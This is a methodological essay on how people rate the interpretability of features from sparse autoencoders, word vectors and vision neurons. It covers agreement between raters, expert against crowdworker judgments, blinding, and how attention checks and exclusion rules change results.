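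In the main study, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Gemini Flash 2.0 (0.80), QwQ 32b (0.78) and Llama 3.1 70b (0.76) did slightly worse. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8b reached 0.52 and found the intruder only 27% of the time. It is unclear how many features the comparison of models used, since its caption mentions 56 and the text mentions 105. A separate comparison of scoring methods lists 0.75 for an unidentified language model.

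Noise in the human scores accounts for only part of the gap between 0.83 and 1. With 10 to 20 trials per feature and the same assumptions as before, the human scores have a reliability of 0.87 to 0.93, so the noise ceiling is 0.93 to 0.96. The larger models mostly correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.90, so they may have had something in common that the human rater lacked. Their scores were also less noisy, because they answered far more trials per feature than the human did.

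### Ratings without a second opinion

A feature for watermelons might be active on some passages about watermelons and inactive on others. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on the new texts. If it wasn't, the feature might be insensitive, or the new text might not resemble the originals closely enough, so they asked people to judge the resemblance.

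Annotators saw several examples that activated a feature and rated another text as "indistinguishable", "closely related", "weakly related" or "unrelated", without knowing where it came from. They chose "indistinguishable" for 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature and for 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated.

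The last result shows that the annotators could do the task, at least in easy cases. The 4-point difference between 79% and 83% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 14 points in favour of the generated texts to 22 points against them. The study included only features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, and people presumably agree more about these than about average features. Tian and colleagues report no agreement figure. Their results add up to one rating for each of the 102 texts, which would make agreement impossible to calculate. At least one author was among the annotators.

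Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, had people rate how well 81 written explanations of features fitted 700 snippets of text, on a four-point scale. Each explanation's score was an average over at least five snippets. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, an automatic method in which a language model uses the explanation to judge whether the right words in a snippet are highlighted. The main text gives no measure of agreement between raters, so it's hard to tell how good 0.69 is. It would be 73% of the highest correlation possible if the human scores had a reliability of 0.9, and 89% if their reliability was 0.6.

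### Older evidence from word vectors

Researchers measured agreement on similar tasks years before anyone applied SAEs to large language models. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Researchers can test each position in the list (a dimension) with the word intrusion task used for topics, using the words with the highest values on that dimension.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) compared ordinary word vectors with longer ones that consist mostly of zeros. For each type of vector, three judges answered 100 trials that asked which word didn't belong. In one trial, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and "identity", and the answer was "identity".

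| | Mean accuracy | Agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 57% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Sparse vectors | 71% | 77% | 0.45 |

In the text of their paper, Faruqui and colleagues report that agreement rose from 57% to 71%, but these figures are the accuracies. They also apparently counted two judges who picked different wrong words as agreeing. An agreement of 77% and a kappa of 0.45 imply a chance agreement of 58%, whereas judges who choose among five words at random agree 20% of the time. Comparing only whether the judges were right or wrong, with an accuracy of 71%, gives almost the same chance agreement (0.71² + 0.29² = 0.59). By that measure, judges who guessed on every trial would agree 68% of the time.

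For right-or-wrong answers, kappa is close to the reliability of one judgment, so these figures also provide a check on the running example. A kappa of 0.45 with 71% accuracy implies a standard deviation of 0.30 between trials, and the ordinary vectors give 0.31. But every judge saw the same five words in a given trial, so the standard deviation between dimensions must have been smaller. Faruqui and colleagues also chose the dimensions on which words differed most, rather than a random sample.

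In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained a sparse autoencoder on two sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec, so their study is a fairly close precursor to the SAE studies. For each set, they tested the original vectors, their own version and the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues (SPOWV). Each of the six conditions included 300 dimensions, and three crowdworkers answered each question. The accuracies below are for the majority answer, or for a randomly chosen answer if all three workers disagreed. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

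| Vectors | Majority answer correct | At least two agree | All three agree | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 76% | 22% | 40% |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 28% | 74% | 21% | 39% |
| SPINE from GloVe | 68% | 83% | 47% | 59% |
| word2vec | 26% | 77% | 18% | 38% |
| SPOWV from word2vec | 42% | 79% | 28% | 45% |
| SPINE from word2vec | 75% | 91% | 48% | 62% |
| *Guessing* | *20%* | *52%* | *4%* | *20%* |

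Guessing alone would make at least two workers agree 52% of the time, so the figures for "at least two agree" are less impressive than they look. In the first row, for the original GloVe vectors, the majority did barely better than chance, yet pairs of workers chose the same word twice as often as chance would predict, so they must often have agreed on the wrong word. Perhaps one of the real words stood out. The highest words on one GloVe dimension were "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational", and many people would remove "kashmir" whatever the intruder was. But careless workers who always clicked the first option would produce the same pattern, and the published percentages aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

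Agreement on SPINE's dimensions was lower in a later study, *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024), where at least two of three annotators agreed in 58% of cases for SPINE and 55% for a rival method, SINr-NR. These annotators could also answer that they were hesitating between two words or that they found no consistency among the words. More possible answers make agreement less likely, so the drop from 83% or 91% doesn't show that the later annotators were worse. In 14% of the SPINE cases, annotators were fairly sure of an intruder but picked the wrong word.

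### Clusters in BERT and descriptions of neurons

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped words according to how the language model BERT represents them in context. Three annotators judged whether each of 279 of the resulting clusters was meaningful. After they settled their disagreements in a consolidation step, 87% of the clusters counted as meaningful. The paper reports an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, which is "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

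However, the detailed results in the appendix compare each annotator with the consolidated answers, not with the other annotators. This overstates agreement, because the consolidated answers came from the annotators themselves. Each annotator matched the consolidated answers on about 92% of the clusters. If the annotators' mismatches fell on different clusters, as they would if the majority decided each consolidated answer, two annotators would have agreed on only about 83%. Because so many answers were "yes", the kappa between annotators would then be roughly 0.2. It would be higher if the annotators often differed from the consolidated answers on the same clusters.

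The annotators also judged whether two neighbouring clusters could form a meaningful larger one. They matched the consolidated answers less often on this task, 82% of the time, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.64, because the answers were less lopsided, with only 76% of the pairs counted as meaningful.

Agreement is harder to define when people describe a feature in their own words. If one person writes "dogs" and another writes "animal faces", they partly agree, but percent agreement can't capture that. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) collected such descriptions by showing Mechanical Turk workers image regions that activate a neuron and asking what the regions had in common. It gathered three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons and similar units from seven vision models, and used them to train MILAN, which writes such descriptions automatically.

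The main results compare MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts with a language model. On neurons that weren't in MILAN's training data, the average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.52. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how high two people's descriptions score against each other.

People's descriptions of neurons may not agree very closely. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) criticises the human descriptions as very noisy. It reports that giving every neuron in one network the same label, "depictions", scored higher against the human descriptions than MILAN and two other methods did. A constant label contains no information about any particular neuron, so the evaluation was clearly flawed. But the similarity measure could be at fault as well as the descriptions, since it may reward a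 vague word that is slightly similar to everything. The paper also promotes a competing method, which doesn't make the result wrong but is a reason to want direct figures for agreement between people.

### Which figures can be compared?

| Study | Task | Raters | Items | Published figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Intruder among five snippets | The two authors | 40 SAE features, 3–5 trials each | Correlation 0.87 | Two raters' per-feature scores |
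| Tian and colleagues | Resemblance, four levels | Annotators, including at least one author | 102 texts | None | – |
| Paulo and colleagues | Fit of explanation, four levels | People, number not stated | 81 explanations, 700 snippets | Correlation 0.69 | People with fuzzing |
| Faruqui and colleagues | Intruder among five words | Three judges | 100 trials per type of vector | Kappa 0.40 and 0.45 | Right or wrong answers, apparently |
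| Subramanian and colleagues | Intruder among five words | Three crowdworkers per question | 300 dimensions per condition | All three agree: 18% to 48% | Chosen words |
| *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* | Word intruder, hesitation allowed | Three annotators | Dimensions of two methods | At least two agree: 55% and 58% | Annotators' decisions |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Is the cluster meaningful? | Three annotators | 279 clusters | Kappa 0.61 | Annotators with consolidated answers |
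| *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* | Free description | Three crowdworkers per unit | About 20,000 units | BERTScore 0.27 to 0.52 | Machine with people |

Comparisons within a study are the safest. Under the same conditions, raters agreed more about SPINE's dimensions than about the original word vectors, and Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors also produced more agreement than the originals. The coefficients from the two older intruder tests aren't comparable with each other. With 20% as the chance level, the pairs' agreement in the SPINE study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5 for SPINE and 0.2 to 0.3 for the original vectors. These values measure agreement on which word people chose, while the 0.40 and 0.45 from the other test measure agreement on whether people were right or wrong.

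Paulo and Belrose's 0.87 differs from the other figures because it is a correlation between averages over several trials, so it needn't conflict with a kappa of 0.45 between single answers. If single answers have a reliability of 0.45 and each comes from a new trial, averages of four have a reliability of 0.77, which is at the lower end of the interval for 0.87. Dalvi and colleagues' 0.61 should not be used in such comparisons until someone calculates the agreement between their annotators.

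Of the three studies of SAE features in the table, only Paulo and Belrose report a figure for agreement between people. Three studies are too few to estimate how often researchers leave it out.

### Which features divide raters?

Raters seem to disagree more about weak activations. In Paulo and Belrose's study, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points higher on the strongest tenth of a feature's range than on the weakest. If accuracy fell from 78% to 58% and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other four options, two raters would choose the same snippet 38% of the time instead of 62%. Accuracy varied less for the clearest features, staying above 75% throughout the range. A study that shows raters only top activations will therefore tend to find more agreement than one that samples the whole range, even for the same features.

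The SPINE results show that raters also agree less about which option is the intruder when a feature is incoherent. But if researchers record only whether each answer was right, agreement is lowest for features of medium difficulty. Two raters who each have a 50% chance of answering correctly get the same result half the time, compared with 68% of the time for two raters guessing among five options. Which features raters disagree about therefore depends partly on how researchers score the answers.

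Raters probably also disagree about features whose meaning is visible only in context. Dalvi and colleagues found two clusters of decimal numbers that look almost identical as lists, but in the original sentences one cluster contains percentages and the other contains amounts of money. Two annotators could easily agree that both clusters are meaningful and still name them differently, and the published kappa measures only agreement on whether a cluster is meaningful. The annotators ended up with 174 different labels for the 279 clusters, so they had many opportunities to disagree about names.

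## Do experts and crowdworkers judge features differently?

Raters in the studies so far range from researchers who designed the test to Mechanical Turk workers. If these groups judge features differently, a result from one group may not hold for the other. But "expert" can mean several things, and different kinds of expertise don't all have the same effect on ratings.

### What expertise could change

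Someone who knows interpretability research has seen many features and is not surprised when one responds only to commas. Someone who knows a feature's subject matter, such as proteins, pathology or code, can recognise concepts that most people have never heard of. Practice at the task is a third kind of expertise, which anyone can acquire in a few dozen trials with feedback. A computer scientist who rates the features of a protein model may have years of research experience and plenty of practice but know nothing about proteins.

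Any of these could raise the average accuracy or reduce the noise, but neither effect would reverse a comparison of methods. In the running example, raters find the intruder in 65% of trials for SAE A and 70% for SAE B. If experts scored 75% and 80%, B would still be ahead. Carelessness doesn't change the order either. If raters guess in a fifth of the trials, A's score falls to 56% and B's to 60%. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, so it takes more data to detect.

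The order changes only if expertise helps more with one method's features than with the other's, which statisticians call an interaction between rater and method. Suppose 10% of A's features and 30% of B's concern specialist subjects, and the accuracies of 65% and 70% come from raters who know those subjects and do equally well on all of them. Laypeople match these raters on the ordinary features but can only guess on the specialist ones. They would score

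A: 0.9 × 65% + 0.1 × 20% = 60.5%

B: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%

B is 5 points ahead when experts rate the features and 5.5 points behind when laypeople do. B's advantage would disappear even if only 19% of its features were specialist.

Subject knowledge seems the most likely cause of such a reversal, because dictionaries can differ in the subjects they cover. Practice could also cause one if raters always saw A's features before B's, but mixing the order prevents that. Raters with research experience might favour a method whose features resemble well-known published examples.

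### One experiment, in the laboratory and online

Borowski and colleagues expected experts and laypeople to differ on their two-alternative forced-choice task, and tested this in a second laboratory experiment. The ten experts had worked with image networks or were at least familiar with them, and most also knew the technique that produces the synthetic images. The 13 laypeople heard a simpler explanation that called strongly activating images the "favorite images" of a computer program. Both groups saw the same images, and each person completed 160 main trials.

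Experts and laypeople did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.44). Both groups did better with natural reference images than with synthetic ones, by margins that did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). Among the experts, people who had used the technique did not consistently do better than people who had only heard of it, although some of these subgroups contained only one person.

A study of 23 people can miss a real difference between groups, but the published test statistics limit how large that difference could be. The F statistic is 230.2 for the advantage of natural images and 0.4 for the difference in that advantage between the groups. The square roots are t values of 15.2 and 0.63. The difference between two groups has twice the standard error of their average, so the groups' advantages differed by 2 × 0.63 / 15.2, or about 8% of the average advantage. The 95% interval for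 this difference extends to about 36% of the average advantage.

The advantage of natural images was 9 percentage points with a single reference image and 19 points with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. If it averaged about 14 points, experts and laypeople could differ by up to 5 points in how much the natural images helped them. That difference is too small to reverse a 14-point advantage, but it is as large as the difference between A and B in the running example, so the experiment is much less reassuring about comparisons of similar methods.

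Much of the same team then moved the experiment to Mechanical Turk in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They recruited 130 crowdworkers for natural images and another 130 for synthetic ones. Each group was 13 times the size of the first laboratory experiment, whose ten participants were all experts. They chose this group size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Each crowdworker answered only nine main trials and had to pass several attention checks.

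| Experiment | Participants | Natural images | Synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 10 experts | 92% | 82% | 10 points |
| Second laboratory experiment, same layout | 10 experts, 13 laypeople | 91% | 72% | 19 points |
| Mechanical Turk | 260 crowdworkers | 84% | 65% | 19 points |

The crowdworkers were less accurate than either laboratory group but ranked the two kinds of image in the same order. Careless guessing cannot fully explain their results, because it would have made the difference smaller than in the first experiment, but it nearly doubled. A lack of expertise does not convincingly explain them either, since the second laboratory experiment also found a difference of 19 points and no detectable effect of expertise. Part of the explanation may be that scores of 92% leave little room for a difference to show. Zimmermann and colleagues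 calculate that the effect was 2.1 times as large online when measured in accuracy but only 1.35 times as large in odds, which this ceiling affects less. The experiments also used different sets of features.

Their main experiment used a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy activated the feature more strongly. Crowdworkers were right in 60% of trials without reference images and in roughly 67% with any of four kinds of reference image. The two first authors also did the task, to show how well a fully engaged rater who understood it could do. They scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers and also found the four kinds of reference image about equally useful. This small lead may overstate the benefit of expertise, because the authors had labelled the photographs beforehand and saw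 them again in every condition.

### When the subject is unfamiliar

Those experiments used photographs of subjects nearly everyone can recognise, such as animals and food. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, included a subject that most people know less about. They tested explanations of a network's decisions rather than features, but raters face a similar problem. Participants saw an image and the label a network had given it, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a GradCAM heatmap, which shows the image regions that influenced the network. Others saw the image's "nearest neighbours", the three training images with the same label whose representations in the network are most similar to that of the image.

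| Participants and images | No explanation | Heatmap | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, 1,000 varied categories | 72.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| Machine-learning experts, 1,000 varied categories | – | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Laypeople, 120 dog breeds | 61.7% | 60.6% | 57.2% |

For the varied categories, laypeople and experts both did better with neighbours than with heatmaps. The difference looks larger for experts, but it comes from 11 doctoral students and postdocs, five who used heatmaps and six who used neighbours. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.09, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of heatmaps to 19 points in favour of neighbours. Nguyen and colleagues describe neighbours as significantly more useful to experts, which is too strong a claim for a sample this small.

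The order reversed for dog breeds. Laypeople were significantly less accurate with neighbours, the best explanation for varied categories, than with no explanation. When the network had mistaken one breed for another, the neighbours often showed a nearly identical dog, and people who couldn't tell the breeds apart took this as confirmation of the wrong label. A dog show judge might have spotted the differences immediately.

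This suggests, but does not prove, that a comparison can depend on what raters know. Nguyen and colleagues varied the images rather than the raters, and recruited no dog experts. The averages also include many images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network. When results for unaltered dog photographs were weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, neighbours were again the best explanation, at 82.9%. When participants said beforehand whether they knew a category, knowing it accounted for only about 1 to 6 points of accuracy.

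In biology and medicine, the gap in knowledge between laypeople and experts can be much wider than the gap between a dog owner and a dog judge. In an intruder test for a feature that is active on dividing cells in tissue samples, a pathologist might find the intruder at a glance, while a layperson might see only purple spots in all five images. For features of Boltz-1, the protein network in Jedryszek and Crook's study, a layperson could compare the letters for the highlighted amino acids but would not know what that part of the protein does. A score near 20% from such raters would show that laypeople see nothing in common among the inputs, but experts might still see a pattern.

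Conversely, a feature for source code could get a high score from laypeople who don't understand it at all. Suppose its examples highlight the line where a program fails to close a file, and the intruder highlights a random word in a comment. A rater who has never programmed could still pick the intruder because it is the only option that contains ordinary English.

### Errors that averaging can and cannot remove

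Researchers who study language have compared experts with crowdworkers for much longer. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines. On average, a single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.43, while a single expert's ratings correlated with those of the other five at 0.58.

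Snow and colleagues then tested how many workers' ratings they had to average for the result to agree with the experts as well as one expert did.

| Scale | Correlation, one expert | Correlation, ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
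| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

On average across the scales, four workers matched one expert. For fear, ten workers were not enough, but extrapolating from the correlations for one and ten workers, using the reasoning behind the Spearman-Brown formula, suggests that about 15 would have been. All 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total, so using 15 workers would still have been cheap.

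In another task, workers decided which sense of "president" a passage used. They disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 passages, by nine votes to one, and they were right. The passage was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was for the head of a company.

These results support using crowdworkers when the task needs only everyday knowledge and their errors are mostly independent. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If no crowdworker can recognise a dividing cell, averaging 1,000 answers will give a very precise estimate but won't correct the errors they share.

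The choice of raters did change the conclusion in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). Crowdworkers and English teachers rated short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. People had written some of the stories, and GPT-2, an early language model, had written the others. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two sources. When each crowdworker saw only one kind of story, the two kinds received similar average scores, which would suggest that GPT-2 wrote about as well as people. These crowdworkers had met strict requirements on experience, past approval and location.

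When crowdworkers saw a human-written story and a GPT-2 story side by side for the same prompt, they rated the human one significantly higher. So they could tell the two apart, but had no standard of comparison when they saw only one kind. The same could easily happen when crowdworkers rate features on a scale. A rater who sees only features from a poor dictionary may start giving 4 out of 5 to anything that makes some sense. An intruder test is less prone to this problem because the options appear together and one of them is correct.

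Ratings also vary between groups of crowdworkers. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task on three days with different workers who had the same qualifications. The mean relevance rating of the same human-written stories was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third, a significant drop. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the stories 3.45 for coherence, compared with 3.92 to 4.11 on the three days with workers from English-speaking countries. Researchers who test two SAEs on different days could therefore mistake a difference between workers for a difference between the SAEs. They can avoid this by collecting judgments of both SAEs at the same time from the same pool of workers.

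*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge a text by its form rather than its content. It also cites work that recommends experts for judging whether a text is useful or repetitive but considers crowdworkers suitable for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

Raters who attend to form would favour features with simple patterns. Suppose one feature is active on the word "bank" in any context and another on descriptions of someone breaking a promise. The first shows the same highlighted word in every example, so a hurried rater will approve of it immediately. The second may look like five unrelated sentences until the rater has read them all. An SAE with many single-word features would then score higher than one with more abstract features, even if careful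 readers found both equally coherent. Experts can make the same mistake when they hurry. Karpinska and colleagues found that even teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on human ones and agreed less about them.

### Researchers as raters, and what blinding can do

Researchers who rate the features themselves avoid many of these problems. They understand the task, care about doing it properly, and have seen enough features to recognise unusual ones. But they also hope for a particular result, and a small bias is enough to matter. Suppose that two dictionaries are equally good, and that a fifth of the features in each are borderline, so either answer looks reasonable. A researcher who accepts 60% of the borderline features from the new method but only 40% from the old one will rate the new method 4 percentage points higher (0.2 × 20).

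An intruder test leaves less room for this bias, because the correct answer doesn't depend on what the rater hopes to find. A researcher could still spend longer on features from the method they favour. Researchers who wrote the test software also know how it works. Paulo and Belrose rated their own intruder trials, in which the intruder's highlighted words were chosen at random. A rater who knows this can look for highlighting that seems arbitrary without working out what the other snippets share.

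Studies usually have only a few expert raters, and these raters tend to share habits because people who work together learn from each other what a "good" feature looks like. They may agree closely for that reason, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how others would judge. With two raters, it is also impossible to tell whether a result holds for researchers in general or only for those two people.

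Blinding means hiding from raters which method produced each feature. Researchers mix features from both methods in random order and show them in the same format with the same number of examples. Someone else keeps the key until all the ratings are complete. This removes the most direct bias, because a rater who doesn't know where a borderline feature came from cannot knowingly favour one method.

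Bricken and colleagues compared SAE features with single neurons by having an author rate both blind. This was clearly better than rating them with the labels visible, but blinding works only if the items don't reveal their source. Anyone on the project would have suspected that an item active on several unrelated things was a neuron. Blinding should work better for comparing two SAEs trained by similar methods, because they are harder to tell apart. In Zimmermann and colleagues' study, the authors could not be blind to the kind of reference image, because the synthetic images look nothing like photographs.

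Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters to guess the source of each item after rating it. Raters may guess correctly even when blinding worked, because if SAE features really are more coherent than neurons, a rater who calls every coherent item an SAE feature will often be right. A better check is to compare guesses among items that received the same rating. If the rater can still identify the source, they are using some cue other than coherence, perhaps the typical strength of the activations or the number of words highlighted in the display.

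Even perfect blinding does not change a rater's standards. A researcher who thinks a feature should correspond to a single word will apply that view to both methods equally, which favors the method that finds more single-word features. Blinding also does not affect decisions made before the rating starts, such as which layer to test, which features to leave out and which examples to show. Recruiting researchers from outside the project helps reduce the influence of hopes for a particular result and of some rating habits. Drawing the features at random from both dictionaries keeps the team from choosing which ones to leave out.

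### Matching the raters to the claim

Raters should come from the population that a study's claim is about. Coherence is defined by what people see in a feature's inputs, and people differ in what they can see, so no group of raters is best for every study.

| Claim about the features | Suitable raters |
|---|---|
| People in general can see what the inputs have in common | Laypeople, including crowdworkers |
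| Interpretability researchers can make sense of them | Researchers from outside the project |
| They correspond to concepts in biology, medicine or programming | Specialists in that field from outside the project |

If crowdworkers find that A's features make more sense than B's, that is a legitimate finding about crowdworkers, even if biologists would disagree. It would be a mistake to report it as a finding about everyone.

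Choosing between experts and crowdworkers is harder for a general language model because its dictionary may contain features for cookery, tax law and Python, and nobody is an expert on everything. Someone who doesn't know which SAE each feature came from can sort the features by subject and assign the specialist ones to people who know the field. The sorting rule must be the same for both SAEs.

When it is unclear whether expertise matters, researchers can give a random subset of features from both SAEs to experts and laypeople and calculate

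(experts − laypeople for B) − (experts − laypeople for A)

In the example with specialist features, this would be (70 − 55) − (65 − 60.5) = 10.5 points. Both groups should judge the same features, so differences in difficulty between features largely cancel out. A result close to zero, with a margin of error well below the difference between the methods, would justify leaving the remaining features to crowdworkers. A non-significant result from a handful of experts would not be enough, because its margin of error could easily be larger than the 5 points that separate A and B.

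## What do attention checks and exclusion rules do to the results?

Crowdworkers paid a fixed amount per task earn the most per hour by clicking without looking, so researchers who recruit online discard data from people who don't seem to have tried. For their 2023 comparison of nine image networks, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 133,310 trials on Mechanical Turk and kept 76,000, or 57%. Each worker completed 40 real trials with two options each, plus five catch trials with obvious answers to detect inattentive raters.

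### The filters one by one

The first filter, applied before anyone started, required workers to be in one of six English-speaking countries and to have at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. These qualifications belong to an account, and the person using it may not have earned them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker numbers.

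Workers then had to answer at least five hand-picked practice trials correctly within a limited number of attempts. The limit is two attempts in the paper's main text but three in its appendix. A random clicker gets five two-option trials right 3% of the time. If every attempt consists of five new trials, 6% of random clickers pass within two attempts and 9% within three. Among workers who are right on 90% of such trials, 17% fail with two attempts and 7% with three, so the discrepancy affects them more than it affects random clickers.

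Workers also had to spend at least 15 seconds on the instructions and 135 seconds on the whole task. Including practice, the task has at least 50 trials, so 135 seconds allows less than three seconds per trial. Workers were paid $2.79 at a target of $15 an hour, which implies that a typical worker needs about 11 minutes. The minimum excludes only people who work more than about five times as fast as that, and someone clicking at random can pass by waiting. The maximum was 2,500 seconds, because anyone slower had presumably interrupted the task.

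Another rule rejected workers who chose the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials. It detects workers who keep pressing one key but not those who alternate between two.

The catch-trial rule required at least four correct answers out of five. Zimmermann and colleagues also excluded data from workers whom a technical fault had allowed to take part more than once. This was the only reason for rejecting 10,570 trials. Leaving those trials out raises the pass rate from 57% to 62%, so the lower figure somewhat exaggerates how many workers were careless.

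Most participants passed each individual check, but several checks together can still exclude many people. If five independent checks each pass 90% of workers, only 59% will pass all five. The rules can matter as much as the workers do. In their 2021 experiment with partly covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues used somewhat looser limits and analysed data from 250 of 323 crowdworkers (77%). Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, discuss a study in which only 2.6% of participants were judged viable. They consider this unusually low and argue that researchers, rather than the platform, are responsible for ensuring good data.

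### What a catch-trial rule catches

If a worker answers each catch trial correctly with probability c, the probability of passing "four of five" is

c⁵ + 5c⁴(1 − c)

For a random clicker with two options, c is 0.5 and the result is 19%. The 2021 experiment required raters to pass at least two of three checks, which a random clicker does half the time.

| Rule | Random clicker passes, two options | Random clicker passes, five options | Worker who is right on 90% fails | Worker who is right on 98% fails |
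|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 50% | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 19% | 0.7% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Five of five | 3% | 0.03% | 41% | 10% |

Suppose a fifth of all workers click at random and the rest answer 98% of catch trials correctly. With two options per trial, random clickers still make up 11% of the workers who pass at least two of three catch trials, and 4.5% of those who pass at least four of five. In an intruder test with five options, requiring four of five reduces their share to 0.2%. The same number of catch trials therefore leaves far fewer random clickers in an intruder test than in a two-alternative forced choice.

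These figures are for workers who never look at the trials. A worker who pays attention half the time and clicks at random otherwise gets about 74% of two-option catch trials right and passes a rule requiring at least four correct out of five 61% of the time. Catch trials often miss this kind of worker, who may well be more common than someone who ignores every trial.

The rule also depends on the catch trials being obvious. In the 2021 experiment, the two first authors chose the trials they considered easiest. Because one group of workers saw no reference images, the researchers replaced one of the two photographs to make the answer obvious without the references. What seems obvious to a researcher may still puzzle other people, and the only way to find out is to try the checks on people who are known to be attentive. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent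 responding across online survey platforms*, did this in person with 211 people and 12 checks meant to detect AI. More than 16% of these people failed some of the checks.

### What random answers cost

If a share g of all answers is random, the observed accuracy for a method with true accuracy P is

(1 − g)P + g × chance level

If a fraction g of answers is random, the measured difference between two methods is (1 − g) times the true difference, because the chance level cancels in the subtraction. The sample needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so it increases by a factor of 1/(1 − g)² if the noise stays the same. A study needs 23% more data with 10% random answers, 56% more with 20%, and almost three times as much with 40%.

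Random answers also change the noise. They pull the scores of good and bad features closer together, which reduces the spread between features as well as the difference between methods. In the running example, 20% random answers raise the required number of features by 74% if each feature gets one judgment, but by only 16% if each gets ten. The increase is smaller with ten judgments because most of the noise then comes from differences between features, which random answers shrink, whereas with one judgment nearly all of it comes from individual answers.

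Filtering also discards data. Suppose a filter removes every random answer but keeps only 62% of the data. By the simple formula, a comparison using all the data would be more precise if (1 − g)² is above 0.62, that is, if fewer than 21% of the answers are random. Nobody knows the true share in the 2023 study, so its filters may have made the comparison between networks less precise. They would still have made the average accuracies more realistic, because random answers pull them towards 50%.

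This calculation assumes that random answers are equally common for both methods. If 10% of the answers for SAE A are random and 20% of those for SAE B are, A scores 60.5% and B scores 60%, which hides B's true lead of 5 points. The rates can differ because different people rate each method, as in the 2023 study, which used new workers for each network, or because one method's features are so confusing that people give up. Giving each worker features from both methods removes the differences between groups of workers, but people may still give up more often on the confusing features.

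### When the filter changes the answer

Catch trials are meant to measure attention, but they also measure ability. In a hypothetical study where nobody clicks at random, half the workers answer 75% of the real trials and 98% of the catch trials correctly, and the other half answer 60% and 80% correctly. Average accuracy on the real trials is 67.5%. Requiring workers to pass at least four of five catch trials excludes 26% of the weaker group and almost none of the stronger one, which raises the average to 68.6%. Requiring all five raises it to 71%. The stricter rule adds 3.5 points even though there were no careless answers to remove, and the result no longer describes the population that the study recruited from.

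Filtering workers by their accuracy on the real trials would be much worse. Suppose a dictionary's features are all incoherent, so every worker guesses on 40 two-option trials. Some workers will score well above 50% by luck. If the researchers keep only the better half, the average rises to about 56% and the features look meaningful. Neither study by Zimmermann and colleagues excluded workers for their accuracy on the real trials.

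Applying the same exclusion rule to both methods will often leave their order unchanged, though it may change the size of the difference. Applying different rules is riskier. In the 2021 experiment, workers who saw reference images had to get all four trials of a practice block right, with up to five attempts. Workers without reference images had no such requirement, because their practice trials had no obvious answer. Some of the difference between the groups (roughly 67% against 60%) could therefore come from this requirement, though probably only a small part, because five attempts are generous. In the imaginary study above, the same requirement would raise the average by only 0.3 points.

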